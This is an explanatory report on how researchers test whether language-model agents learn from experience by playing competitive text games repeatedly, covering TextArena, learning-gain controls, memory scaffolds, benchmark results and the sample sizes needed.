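# Competitive text games as tests of whether language-model agents learn from experience

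## What does it mean to test a language model by having it play text games repeatedly?

A text game is a game that can be played entirely in writing, such as chess with typed moves, poker with the cards described in words, or haggling over goods. Researchers use competitive text games to test large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which take in text and reply in text. Most of these tests measure how well a model plays. In a newer kind of test, a model plays the same game repeatedly with access to some record of its earlier games, and researchers measure whether its play improves.

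People often get better at a game by playing it repeatedly. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (Guo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Othello, where a beginner may well choose whichever move flips the most discs. This can leave the player with few moves later or open up a good square for the opponent, even though it looks like progress. Players often learn this after some games, and then judge the same position differently without being told anything new about the rules.

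A language model has no obvious way to do the same. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine its replies, and playing a game does not change them. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call this property "static-after-shipping" in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* and regard it as a major obstacle to building systems that can navigate unfamiliar environments. If the weights stay fixed, a model can benefit from earlier games only through the text it reads.

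### One turn of a game

*TextArena* (Guertler, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced an open-source library of text games that other researchers have since built on. The library came out of A*STAR, a Singaporean research agency, and IBM's research arm. Models played more than 100,000 games on it in its first year, according to IBM Research's *Can LLMs learn social skills by playing games?*. The paper lists 74 games, some unfinished at the time: 16 for one player (such as Sudoku and Wordle), 47 for two (such as chess, Connect Four, a debate and a negotiation) and 11 for larger groups (such as poker and Diplomacy). By July 2025, the software package contained 100 games.

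These games all run on the same loop. When two models play chess, for example, a program called the environment keeps the true state of the board. It sends the player whose turn it is an observation, a text containing the instructions and an account of the game so far. The model replies with text that must include a move in a fixed notation, such as [e2e4] for moving the king's pawn two squares. The environment finds the move, checks that the rules allow it, updates the board and sends an observation to the opponent. The players alternate until checkmate or a draw, and the environment then returns the result.

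*MINDGAMES* (2026), a report on a competition that ran on TextArena, describes the loop formally. The environment holds a state sₜ, which may include information hidden from a player, such as an opponent's cards. It turns the part that the player may know into text, receives an action in text, and moves to the next state, sₜ₊₁. Each player gets a reward only when the game ends, for example −1 for the loser and +1 for the winner.

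To take part, an agent only has to accept a string of text and return another, so a commercial model, a home-made model and a script of a few lines can all play. People can also play through a website.

The text a model receives grows as the game goes on. In the negotiation example on TextArena's documentation page *Observation Wrapper*, the player first sees only the instructions. On its next turn, it sees the instructions again, followed by its own message and offer, the opponent's reply, a notice that the opponent accepted the trade, and the opponent's new offer, each labeled with its source.

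Checking a move can be simple even in a complicated game. In *Don't Say It*, each player has a secret word and tries to lure the other into saying it, and the environment searches every message for the opponent's word. The penalty for an illegal move ranges from a warning to loss of the game, as TextArena's developer guide, *Create a Game*, explains. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) reports that illegal moves accounted for 78% of the losses of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, in a public chess competition. A model that loses this way may still know a fair amount about chess. If it stops losing this way after a few games, it has learned something, though perhaps only how to write down a legal move.

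Text games differ in whether models play badly because they misread the text. *TextCraft* (Artiles, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) introduces a strategy game on a 32 × 32 grid in which each side gathers resources, raises an army and tries to destroy the other's command centres. Nine models took a quiz of 200 questions about real observations from the game, and all nine answered at least 96% correctly. Yet one of them won 96 of its 100 tournament games and another won only 4, so poor play in this game did not come from misreading the text.

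### Agents, scaffolds and memory

On its own, a language model answers one prompt (the text it gets as input) and stops. It has "no memory between calls", according to *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. To play a whole game, the model needs a program that gives it each observation, passes its moves to the game and stores whatever is worth keeping. An agent is a model plus its scaffold, which is everything apart from the model: prompts, memory, tools and the loop that runs them. Engineers often call the scaffold a "harness", but some, including Hugging Face, use "harness" only for the loop and "scaffold" for what the model works from, such as its instructions and tool descriptions.

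Any score measures the model and its scaffold together, a point Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes about agents in general. Lou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write code to check its own moves, revising the code whenever the environment reported an error. During play, the code caught each illegal move and prompted the model for another. Across 16 two-player games from TextArena, Flash with this scaffold won 56.3% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 38.2%, without any change to Flash's weights. A test that compares an agent's early games with its late ones therefore has to keep the scaffold fixed, or at least record what changed in it.

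An episode is one complete game, from the opening position to a result. A run is a sequence of episodes by one agent that may carry information from each to the next. By default, nothing carries over. Within an episode, the model can respond to the opponent's last move only because that move appears in the prompt. When the next game begins, the prompt contains only the instructions, with no record of the previous game. Unless the scaffold adds something, the model starts its hundredth game exactly as it started its first.

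Scaffolds can give a model information from earlier games in several ways. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), the model chose three of its past games before each new one, or used all of them if it had played fewer than three, and the scaffold added these to the prompt as examples. Other scaffolds keep the model's written reflections on a defeat, or a list of rules it has drawn from many games. Experience means whatever an agent keeps from earlier episodes, including transcripts, results, reflections and notes.

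Lin and colleagues give the arrangement a compact form. In episode e, the agent picks its action from a distribution π_θ(a | h), where θ stands for the model's weights and h for the history in its prompt:

h = (τ₁, τ₂, …, τₑ₋₁, the current game so far)

Each τ is the full record of one earlier episode. Since θ is the same in every episode, play can change from one game to the next only because of h, differences between the games, or chance.

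The history cannot grow forever, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, called the context window, is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Lin and colleagues used models with a window of 32,768 tokens, and they limited each run to three episodes so that every game would fit, although none of their games lasted more than ten moves. In longer runs, the scaffold must drop old games, retrieve only those that seem relevant, or replace the history with a summary (known as compaction). The method used affects what the model can learn from, so a poor result after fifty games might be due to a bad summary or to the model's poor learning.

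In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by text in its prompt, with the weights unchanged. The term became common with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that could pick up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt. Playing games is a harder case because nobody gives the player good examples, and its own moves determine what it sees. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) defines this version as a closed loop in which the weights stay fixed and each action depends on a growing transcript. An agent can meet this definition without improving, and a long transcript full of bad games could just as well make it play worse.

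Notes and reflections also count as in-context methods. They may be stored in an external file between games, but they affect play only when the scaffold puts them back into the model's context. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) groups them with in-context methods for this reason. Training on game records is different because it changes the model's weights.

### Three time scales of improvement

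An agent's play can improve during a turn, a game or a series of games, and these kinds of improvement are easy to confuse.

Within a turn, many current models write out intermediate reasoning before choosing a move. They weigh a few candidate moves and the likely replies, and users can often set how much of this reasoning they do. More reasoning may produce a better move, but it is about the current position and requires no past games.

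An agent can adapt within a single episode. In Colonel Blotto, one of the games in *MINDGAMES*, two players secretly divide a fixed number of troops among several battlefields, and whoever sends more troops to a battlefield takes it. They do this over repeated rounds, so a player who notices that the opponent always neglects the same battlefield can exploit that in the next round. A player who does better in the last round than in the first has adapted, but only within one game. This causes some confusion, because "repeated" can refer to rounds within an episode or to whole episodes, and only repeated episodes can show whether an agent learns from earlier games.

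Finally, an agent can improve across episodes, starting a new game better prepared than it started the last one. This is what most people would mean by learning to play, and it requires the agent to retain experience after a game ends.

The TextCraft study varied reasoning effort, note-taking during a game, and learning across games. Of the 18 models, 14 did best at the highest level of reasoning effort tested. A scratchpad for keeping notes during a game helped only three. To test learning across games, Artiles and colleagues had weak models play scripted opponents and gave the models a handbook of advice drawn from those games. Claude Haiku 4.5 came last in the tournament, where it lost all ten of its games against Claude Sonnet 5. After twelve rounds of practice, with the handbook in its prompt, it won 55% of twenty games against Sonnet.

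Those results are not enough to rank the three time scales, because the handbook and the scratchpad were written differently. A much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote Haiku's handbook after reading its games, whereas the scratchpad held only what each model chose to write down during a game. The results do show that an agent can do poorly on one time scale and still gain on another. They also show why it is risky to infer learning from good play, since a model that reasons well enough from the rules may win every game, including the first, without learning from any of them.

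### What the agent finds out about its play

Feedback is information about how well the agent played, and the simplest kind is the result of the game. The result is hard to dispute, but it is also hard to learn from. A loss after forty moves does not show which move lost the game, and a win may be due more to the opponent's blunders than to the winner's own play. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and *MINDGAMES* lists it among the recurring weaknesses of the agents in its competition.

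A running score gives feedback during the game. Machine-learning researchers call such feedback dense, and a single result at the end sparse. Dense feedback makes it easier to connect an action with its consequence, but it helps only if a higher score reflects a better chance of winning. In Othello, the current disc count is a misleading score, even though the player with more discs at the end wins. Following it leads to the beginner's mistake of flipping as many discs as possible.

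A model can also receive advice in words, whether from a person, another model, or its own review of a game it lost. Unlike a number, this advice can specify which habit to drop and what to do instead. The handbooks in TextCraft held at most eight pieces of advice, each with an action and the situation that should trigger it. One was to build an extractor (a mining structure) on the nearest resource, keep producing workers, and add a barracks once the player had about eight workers.

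The drawback is that advice also reflects what the adviser already knew. If a weak model improves after a strong one coaches it, the improvement may come from lessons learned in the games or from the coach's prior knowledge of how to play. Telling these apart requires an extra comparison, with advice that the same coach writes from the rules alone.

Agents also receive a lot of information besides scores. A warning about an illegal move is a narrow kind of feedback. A transcript of the opponent's moves may show that the opponent opens the same way every time, even though it includes no evaluation of anyone's play.

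### Why researchers chose competitive games

One reason to test language models with repeated games is that ordinary benchmarks become less informative as models improve. A typical benchmark is a fixed list of questions with an answer key, and as models get better, their scores bunch together near the top. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are close to the highest observed and too similar to reliably tell the models apart. They compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the statistical uncertainty in the scores on 60 language-model benchmarks, and found nearly half of the benchmarks saturated. Older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated, and keeping the test questions private did little to prevent it.

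In a competitive game, the opponent sets the difficulty, so results measure a model's ability relative to its opponents. Guertler and colleagues argue that such a measure has no clear upper limit, since models can be ranked as long as they differ in ability. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, makes a similar case for Game Arena, a public platform from Google DeepMind and Kaggle where models play chess, poker and the party game Werewolf.

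The argument is partly right, but it fails for a game like tic-tac-toe, where two competent players always draw, and it depends on having good enough opponents. GPT-6 Astra won the TextCraft tournament with 96 wins in 100 games. Testing whether Astra learns from experience would require stronger opponents, because against these it could win at most four more games out of 100.

Games can also be scored without human opinion, as when a program decides who won at chess. Anthropic describes grading by program as fast, cheap, objective and reproducible, but somewhat brittle when a valid answer arrives in an unexpected form. In a game, for example, a program could reject a good move typed in the wrong notation. Chatbot Arena, an earlier ranking that also compares models with one another, asks people which of two answers they prefer. Guertler and colleagues wanted to avoid the cost and bias of human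 judges, particularly as models begin to outperform the experts who would judge them.

The most useful property of games for studying learning may be that they can be replayed. If a model gets the same exam question twice and is shown the right answer after its first attempt, the second attempt tests little more than copying. A second game of poker has the same rules but a new deal, so an agent has to use what it learned rather than repeat what it did. This is less true of a game such as chess against an opponent that always makes the same replies, because an agent could win by repeating its moves from an earlier victory.

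### Why a leaderboard does not measure learning

TextArena's public leaderboard had covered 283 models by April 2025. It updates its estimate of a player's skill after each match and pools all human players into a single entry called "Humanity". People might look for signs of learning in the leaderboard because the ratings change and the models have played many games.

But ratings mostly move for other reasons. A new entrant's rating shifts while the estimate of its skill is still settling, and again when the field of competitors changes. In early 2026 Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led Game Arena's chess table, well ahead of the Gemini 2.5 generation, and Kelly presents this as a sign of rapid progress in models. That progress came from Google replacing one set of weights with another, and didn't require any model on the table to get better by playing.

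People can also do the learning on an agent's behalf. The *MINDGAMES* competition drew 944 agents from 76 teams and began with an online ladder where teams could develop their entries. A team that studied its defeats, rewrote its prompts and submitted a better agent would have climbed the ladder, even though the team had done the learning and the agent had not. For the final stage, the organisers froze the submissions and reset the ratings, which is the right way to find out which agent is strongest. Even then, a high rank in Secret Mafia, a six-player game of hidden roles, partly reflected an agent's luck or skill in surviving other players' errors.

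A total score can also hide learning. An agent that wins half of its games throughout finishes 200 games with 100 wins, and so does an agent that wins 30% of its first hundred games and 70% of its second hundred. A researcher can tell them apart only by looking at the games in order, and even then a rising win rate may only mean that the opponents got weaker. The quantity of interest is the learning gain, which is an agent's score with its experience minus the same agent's score without it, under otherwise equal conditions.

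## How can learning across games be separated from skill within one game?

Researchers measure how much an agent learns across games by comparing it with a copy that plays the same games but carries nothing from one game to the next.

### Learning gain as a formula

Let k be the number of earlier episodes whose records the agent can use. The learning gain is then

G(k) = E[score with k earlier episodes available] − E[score with none available]

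where E stands for the expected score, meaning the average over a very large number of repetitions. The opponent, the seeds and the compute must be the same in both terms. A seed is a number that fixes a game's random events, so two agents with the same seed get the same cards. Compute matters because an agent that reasons for twice as long before each move may win more often, with or without experience.

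The second term is the fresh-start control, in which the same agent plays the same games but the scaffold wipes its memory before each one. The agent can still reason about its moves and adapt to the opponent during a game. Since both terms include this skill, the subtraction removes it. *lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) includes a scaffold for six video games with a memory module that researchers can switch on and off, which makes such a comparison easy to run.

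The average also has to cover different sets of earlier episodes, because some histories are more useful than others. *When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?* (Jia and Li, 2026) gives an example from simulated driving. The agents, which mostly ran on the small model GPT-4o mini, practised on eight drives, stored what happened, and then had to merge into traffic 100 times. With one set of practice drives, two kinds of memory raised the share of merges without a collision from 51% to about 66%. But when Jia and Li tried ten different sets, each kind of memory helped with only one, and on average memory lowered the collision-free share by about 20 percentage points.

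### An invented example

Suppose an agent plays 400 games of cards against a series of opponents and keeps notes throughout. It wins 40 of its first 100 games and 55 of its last 100. A copy that starts each game without notes from earlier games then plays 400 games with the same deals and opponents in the same order.

| Games | Wins with notes | Wins with a fresh start | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
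| 1–100 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 101–200 | 46 | 45 | 1 |
| 201–300 | 51 | 49 | 2 |
| 301–400 | 55 | 52 | 3 |

The copy could not learn from earlier games, yet its score rose by 12 points, so the opponents must have become easier or the deals more favorable. The notes could therefore account for only 3 of the 15 points, and a difference of three wins in 100 games could easily be luck.

Even a real gain of 3 points might have little to do with strategy. Suppose that in the last 100 games the copy forfeited nine games through illegal moves, and the agent with notes forfeited three. The copy won 52 of the 91 games it finished, and the agent with notes won 55 of 97, which are both about 57%. The notes helped the agent write legal moves, but it didn't win a larger share of the games it finished.

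### Other explanations for a rising score

The fresh-start control cannot test every alternative, so a careful study needs several controls.

| Possible explanation | Control | Sign that the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The model recalls a strategy from its training data | An obscure or altered game | The gain disappears when the rules are new |
| The model reasons well within each game | The fresh-start control | The copy without experience scores just as high |
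| The agent learns the move format | A count of illegal moves | Illegal moves become rarer, but legal play gets no better |
| The agent copies moves from a similar transcript | Positions that no transcript contains | The gain disappears in new positions |
| A longer prompt changes how the model plays | Unrelated text of equal length | The unrelated text helps just as much |
| Later opponents or positions are easier | A fixed order for both agents, or a shuffled one | The copy improves too, or shuffling removes the rise |

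Knowledge from training is difficult to rule out as the source of a gain. Training data includes a great deal about chess and poker, and any of that knowledge a model uses from its first game raises both terms of the formula equally and cancels out. But earlier games can also lead a model to use training knowledge that it didn't use at first. For example, an agent might play an old game under a new name, recognise it after playing it twice, and follow the standard winning strategy from then on. The fresh-start copy has to recognise the game from scratch every time, so the formula gives a positive gain even though the strategy came from the training data.

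Alrashed, Wang and Orabona (2026), in *Cards Against Contamination*, tested how much a model can benefit from having seen a game in training, a problem known as contamination. They designed a new trading card game and trained a small model, SmolLM3-3B, on 2,000 examples of expert play mixed with 8,000 ordinary training examples. Its win rate against a simple search program rose from 16% to 30%. This was far more concentrated exposure than a model would get from a few web pages, so the result shows that contamination can matter, but not how much it helps any commercial model. The researchers also found *Zork* and other classic text adventures in C4, a large collection of web text that developers use for training.

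Alrashed and colleagues argue that dealing new cards does not solve this problem, because the best strategy for a well-known game stays the same from deal to deal. They publish their game's engine but keep the official test's 30 cards private. If the cards leak, they can write new ones without changing the rest of the test.

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) has 20 text games with strange, hidden rules. The player has to discover the rules but does not have to beat an opponent. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. When the models started fresh in every episode, Claude Opus 5 averaged 36.6 across the games and Kimi K3 averaged 31.9. When the prompt included complete records of the earlier episodes, they averaged 48.2 and 48.0. This is good evidence that current models can learn from earlier episodes, since neither the instructions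 nor the training data contained these rules.

Li and colleagues instead define "learning gain" as the rise in score from the first few episodes to the last few. By that measure, Kimi K3 gained 0.3 points in the fresh-start control and Opus 5 lost 5.1. Scores can evidently drift by several points over a short run without any learning, so a rise of that size is little evidence of learning until the change in the control is subtracted.

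Move format can have a large effect on win rate. In the trading card game, a model has to put its move between two markers, or the program plays a random legal move instead. When Alrashed and colleagues had the program look for a legal move anywhere in the reply, Qwen3-235B's win rate against a weak opponent rose from about 20% to 33%. An agent that learned only where to put the markers could therefore improve by up to 13 percentage points. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving the agent a list of legal moves or by reporting illegal moves separately.

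When a situation recurs, an agent may copy its earlier moves. Li and colleagues compared runs in which a game stayed exactly the same with runs in which its characters or layout changed between episodes but its hidden rules did not. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per episode in the unchanging games and 2.2 in the changing ones, while Qwen 3.8 Max improved about equally fast in both. Some of the weaker agents chose the same menu position as before, even though the menu now listed different things. In a game like chess, a researcher could reduce the risk of copying by starting the test games from positions that do not occur in any earlier game.

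Adding text to a prompt can change a model's behaviour even if the text is useless. Jia and Li replaced their agents' memories with irrelevant text of the same length, and the agents merged safely in 80% of drives, more than with either kind of memory. Both the memories and the filler seem to have made the model drive more cautiously. A 15-token instruction to be careful raised the safe share to 98%, and a script that always slowed down and used no language model also reached 98%. In a game, a long prompt might similarly make a model bet less or defend more, which would look like learning if the opponents happened to be aggressive.

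The order of opponents is easier to control for. If both agents meet the same opponents in the same order, any change in difficulty affects them equally. Shuffling the order over several runs also shows whether a gain depends on meeting a particular opponent early.

When another model coaches the agent, a study also needs a rules-only control, in which the advice is written from the rules alone. The TextCraft study included one.

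### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) applied the fresh-start comparison to 12 AI systems. The benchmark comes from the University of California, Berkeley, the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the data company Snorkel AI. It has 301 problems in six sequences: fixing bugs in code, mapping radio signals, estimating patients' survival, querying a database, forecasting furniture sales and playing poker.

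The problems in each sequence have to leave room for improvement, share some hidden structure, and give feedback that helps with later problems. The designers therefore did not just string together questions from existing benchmarks. In a talk about Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), Asawa says that solving the first problem in a mathematics contest probably won't help anyone with the second. In the database sequence, by contrast, one product group stores its prices in cents and the others in dollars. A system that discovers this early can answer later questions with fewer queries.

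Every system goes through each sequence in two conditions. In the stateful condition, it can keep anything it likes from earlier problems. In the stateless condition, the researchers reset it before every problem. The gain on problem t is

gₜ = rₜ(stateful) − rₜ(stateless)

where r is the reward, or score. This is the learning gain with k = t − 1 earlier problems available. A hard problem lowers both rewards, so its difficulty largely cancels out.

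To compare tasks with different scales, Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the largest gain the system could have made:

normalised gain = (mean stateful reward − mean stateless reward) / (maximum reward − mean stateless reward)

A system that averages 0.5 without memory and 0.6 with it, on a task with a maximum of 1, has a normalised gain of 20%. All but one system ran five times in the stateful condition, usually with the problems in a different order within each stage of the sequence.

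The poker task is the closest to this report's subject. A system plays 120 hands of two-player Texas Hold'em, and both players start every hand with 1,000 chips, so each hand is a complete episode. The opponents are three simple programs with fixed habits. One calls every bet and never bluffs, one folds middling cards too easily, and one bets aggressively with weak cards but becomes careful later in the hand. The first and third return later in the sequence, which tests whether the system still benefits from what it learned about them.

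Most of the systems learned little or nothing that helped. The table shows five of them, with total winnings in big blinds. A big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets. The stateless figures were calculated from the published winnings and gains.

| System | Stateful winnings | Stateless winnings | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 343.0 | 284.5 | +58.5 |
| Plain context with Sonnet 4.6 | 339.9 | 316.7 | +23.2 |
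| Plain context with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.4 | 43.5 | +32.9 |
| Plain context with Gemini 3 Flash | 94.8 | 196.8 | −102.0 |
| Notepad with Sonnet 4.6 | 115.4 | 317.0 | −201.6 |

Sonnet with plain context, where the whole history stays in the prompt, finished second in winnings, but it would have won nearly as much with no memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro won far less but gained slightly more from experience. With the notepad, a set of notes that the model rewrites as it plays, Sonnet won almost two thirds less than it would have without one. It may have applied notes about one opponent to the next, though the results alone are not enough to confirm this.

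The best system still had plenty to learn. It won fewer than three big blinds per hand, while Asawa and colleagues estimate that an expert who knew the opponents' habits, but not their cards, would win about 9.5.

The gains are also less certain than their published error margins suggest. Asawa and colleagues ran each stateless baseline only once, because the order of the problems cannot affect a system with no memory. But a model can still make different choices when it plays the same hand twice. The error margins for the gains are identical to those for the stateful winnings, so they leave out any uncertainty in the baseline. Even without that uncertainty, Claude Code's gain of 58.5 had a standard error of 29.4.

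Sonnet 4.6 with plain context came first across all six tasks, with a normalised gain of 25.4%. Adding a notepad reduced Sonnet's gain to 18.2% and GPT-5.4's from 20.1% to 7.8%. ACE, a system that maintains a written playbook, cost the most to run and gained only 8.6%. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context outperforms dedicated memory systems.

That claim holds up well for total reward but has exceptions for gain. Mem0, which extracts memories automatically and retrieves the relevant ones, gained 20.2% with GPT-5.4, about the same as plain context, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained more with a notepad than without. The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page has slightly different figures, with Mem0 at 22.4% and plain context at 18.9% for GPT-5.4. The sequences are also short, which suits plain context. The longest has 120 problems, whereas the full history of thousands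 of games would no longer fit in the prompt.

Elaborate memory can hurt, and Asawa guesses that this is because a model may become confident in what it has already written down and then become harder to correct. Asawa and colleagues report that this kind of failure was common in the database task, where systems kept early, incorrect beliefs despite feedback that their answers were wrong. Halfway through the task sequence, the designers rename tables and move data, so some of what a system has learned becomes false.

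The two failures they document step by step are of other kinds. In the sales task, after learning that it had forecast too many sales in New York, an agent predicted that sales of one bed frame would stay flat at about 228 a year. After the next score, it decided that this was too low and predicted growth from 321 to 580 over five years. Each time, it revised too much based on a single result. In the medical task, an agent decided that 28 of the 36 patient groups did not apply to the current study and submitted the same estimate for all of them, though earlier studies contained relevant evidence.

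### The sceptical view

Even if an agent passes every control, a sceptic can object that the model has learned nothing, because the games have not changed its weights. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, call it a category error to treat "a memo as a mind". They compare an agent's notes to a diary. A lesson written in a diary helps only when the writer looks it up, whereas a lesson the writer has absorbed is available everywhere.

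Part of this disagreement is about what to count as the learner. If the learner includes the scaffold and notes, an agent that plays better with its notes has improved. Xu and colleagues accept that the whole system can improve, but argue that the model's ability without the notes stays the same, and that no game experiment could show otherwise, because an agent without its notes is the same as the fresh-start control.

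They also make a claim that experiments can test, which is that stored examples generalise poorly. Suppose that a strategy game has 20 types of unit, and an agent needs to know which unit wins in each of the 190 possible pairings. It has records of some pairings, and for the rest the model has to work out the answer from those records. Say it gets at most a fraction a of the unrecorded pairings right. To reach an overall accuracy of p, the agent needs records of at least

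(p − a) / (1 − a) × 190

pairings. If a is 60% and the target is 90%, that comes to 143 of the 190. With more types of unit, the number of pairings grows roughly with the square of the number of types. A model that trained its weights on the same records could need far fewer, Xu and colleagues show, provided that the pairings follow a simple enough rule.

The sceptical argument depends on *a* being low. If the model can infer the rule from a few records, such as that heavy units beat light ones, then *a* approaches 100% and the agent needs hardly any more records. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this. The argument therefore depends largely on whether models infer rules from their prompts or only copy examples.

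### Do models infer rules or copy examples?

There is clear evidence that language models copy from earlier text. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the induction head, a small circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it. If a text has mentioned Michael Jordan, this circuit helps the model complete the next "Michael" with "Jordan". In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers switched off the induction heads in three small models that were predicting artificial sequences. Two of the models' predictions fell to chance level, and the third's were only somewhat better. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

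Other work suggests that prompts mostly bring out what a model already has. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) prove that a model trained on a mixture of many tasks can pick up one of them from examples in its prompt. They describe this as identifying the task more than learning it. In *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024) found that examples in a prompt tend to bring out memorised training data, and that models that the examples helped did better the more they had memorised.

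Memorisation cannot be the whole explanation, though. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tested the Pythia family of open models on random-token patterns that were very unlikely to occur in the training data. The models could follow these patterns, but they did worse when the tokens were rarer, which should make no difference to a program that applies an abstract rule. Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning goes beyond memorisation but falls short of a general algorithm.

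In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel (2026) examined the internal activity of three families of models as they learned abstract rules from examples. The circuit that handled the rules was present before the models saw any examples, and its parts contributed up to eight times as much with ten examples as with one. Transferring internal activity from prompts with examples to prompts without them raised accuracy on the latter from 1% to 56%. On this account, models do follow abstract rules, but the examples activate an ability already acquired in training.

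Models may even favour rules more than people do. In the number game, a player sees a few numbers and decides which others belong with them. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) found that people switched between mathematical rules and simple similarity, while models relied more on the rules. But the models needed more examples than people, who could sometimes generalise from just one. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), a study of tasks resembling invented languages, likewise argues that patterns among the visible symbols are not enough to explain how models follow rules.

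These studies make it unlikely that models only copy from their prompts. But several used small models, and all used tasks much simpler than a series of games against an opponent. The distinction between copying and abstract knowledge may also be less clear than it seems. In *Exemplars in Disguise*, Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026) showed that programs which only memorise examples can pass tests meant to detect abstract knowledge. They studied how models learn language in training, but the same problem could affect tests of in-context learning.

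### Testing adaptation by what the agent does

How language-model agents work internally is still disputed, so it makes more sense to define genuine adaptation by behaviour. A player, whether a language-model agent or a person with a notebook, has adapted to experience if its play depends on what that experience contains, its improvement carries over to new situations, and it changes its play when the evidence changes.

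Researchers can test whether an agent relies on the content of its recorded experience by altering that content. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, using four agent designs on tasks that included web shopping and a text-based household simulation. Performance usually fell sharply when they replaced transcripts of past attempts with transcripts from unrelated tasks, but often barely changed when they replaced written summaries with meaningless symbols.

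One of the designs stored only summaries. Removing the summaries made the agent worse, but replacing them with symbols mostly did not. The learning-gain formula would give this agent a positive score, even though the agent made little use of the summaries' content. A researcher who gives an agent a strategy handbook could run the same check by replacing it with a handbook for a different game.

*Learn2Play Bench* includes a simple test of transfer, in which the games' characters and layouts change. Sonnet 5 improved faster than Opus 5 in the unchanging games, but Opus 5 improved faster in the changing ones. In one run, Opus 5 applied a rule it had learned about earlier bosses to new ones, whereas Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences from scratch.

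An agent has reason to revise a lesson when the lesson becomes wrong or turns out to have been too broad. In a gem-making game from the same benchmark, one combination of ingredients failed, and an Opus 5 agent that rewrote its own instructions added a rule against many other combinations, one of which would have worked. The agent had learned from experience by any ordinary measure, since its play depended on what had happened, but the new rule kept it from discovering that the rule was wrong.

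## How many games are needed, and what can ratings hide?

An agent that wins 12 of 20 games has a win rate of 60%, but that could easily be luck. A player that wins half its games in the long run will win at least 12 of 20 about a quarter of the time. A learning gain is the difference between two win rates, so luck in either one can change it.

### Margins of error

If the games are independent and none ends in a draw, the standard error of a win rate p over n games is

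SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If an agent wins 60% of 20 games, the standard error of its win rate is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 20), or about 11 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 60%, so the agent's true win rate could plausibly be from 39% to 81%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many games.

For a learning gain, the errors of the two conditions combine:

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁) / n + p₂(1 − p₂) / n)

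With 20 games in each condition and true win rates of 50% and 60%, the standard error of the difference is about 16 points, which is larger than the 10-point gain.

Before running an experiment, researchers can work out how many games they need. A common standard is 80% power, which means that the test will detect a real gain of a given size four times out of five. They also usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gain. Each condition then needs roughly

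n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

games, where 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and 0.84 from the 80% power. A rise from 50% to 60% takes 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or nearly 400 games in each condition.

| Win rate without experience | Win rate with experience | Games needed in each condition |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 1,562 |
| 50% | 60% | 385 |
| 50% | 70% | 91 |
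| 50% | 80% | 36 |

With 20 games in each condition, a test would detect the rise from 50% to 60% only about one time in ten. The observed gain would have to be about 31 points to count as significant, so any significant result would exaggerate the true 10-point gain at least threefold. This is a reason to be cautious about small experiments, such as those in *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*.

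Far fewer games are enough to detect a large gain. Haiku went from 0 wins in 10 games of TextCraft to 11 in 20, and luck alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

Researchers can also reduce the number of games needed by using the same deals and opponents in both conditions. Results in the two conditions then tend to rise and fall together, and this shared variation cancels out when one result is subtracted from the other. If the correlation between the paired results is 0.3, the number of games needed falls by about 30%, from 385 to 270.

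### Why whole runs need repeating

These formulas assume that games are independent, but games in the same run share a memory. If an agent writes a bad rule in its notes after the third game, the rule may make it lose games throughout the rest of the run, but another run might never produce that rule. If Jia and Li had used only one of their ten sets of practice drives, they could have found either a benefit or a harm, no matter how many test drives they included.

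A standard formula shows how much this matters. If N games come from runs of m games each, and ρ is the correlation between two results from the same run, then the games are worth only about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose ρ is 0.1. Ten runs of 40 games are then worth about 82 independent games, and a single run of 400 games is worth about ten. With a single run, researchers cannot even estimate ρ, because they have no other run to compare it with.

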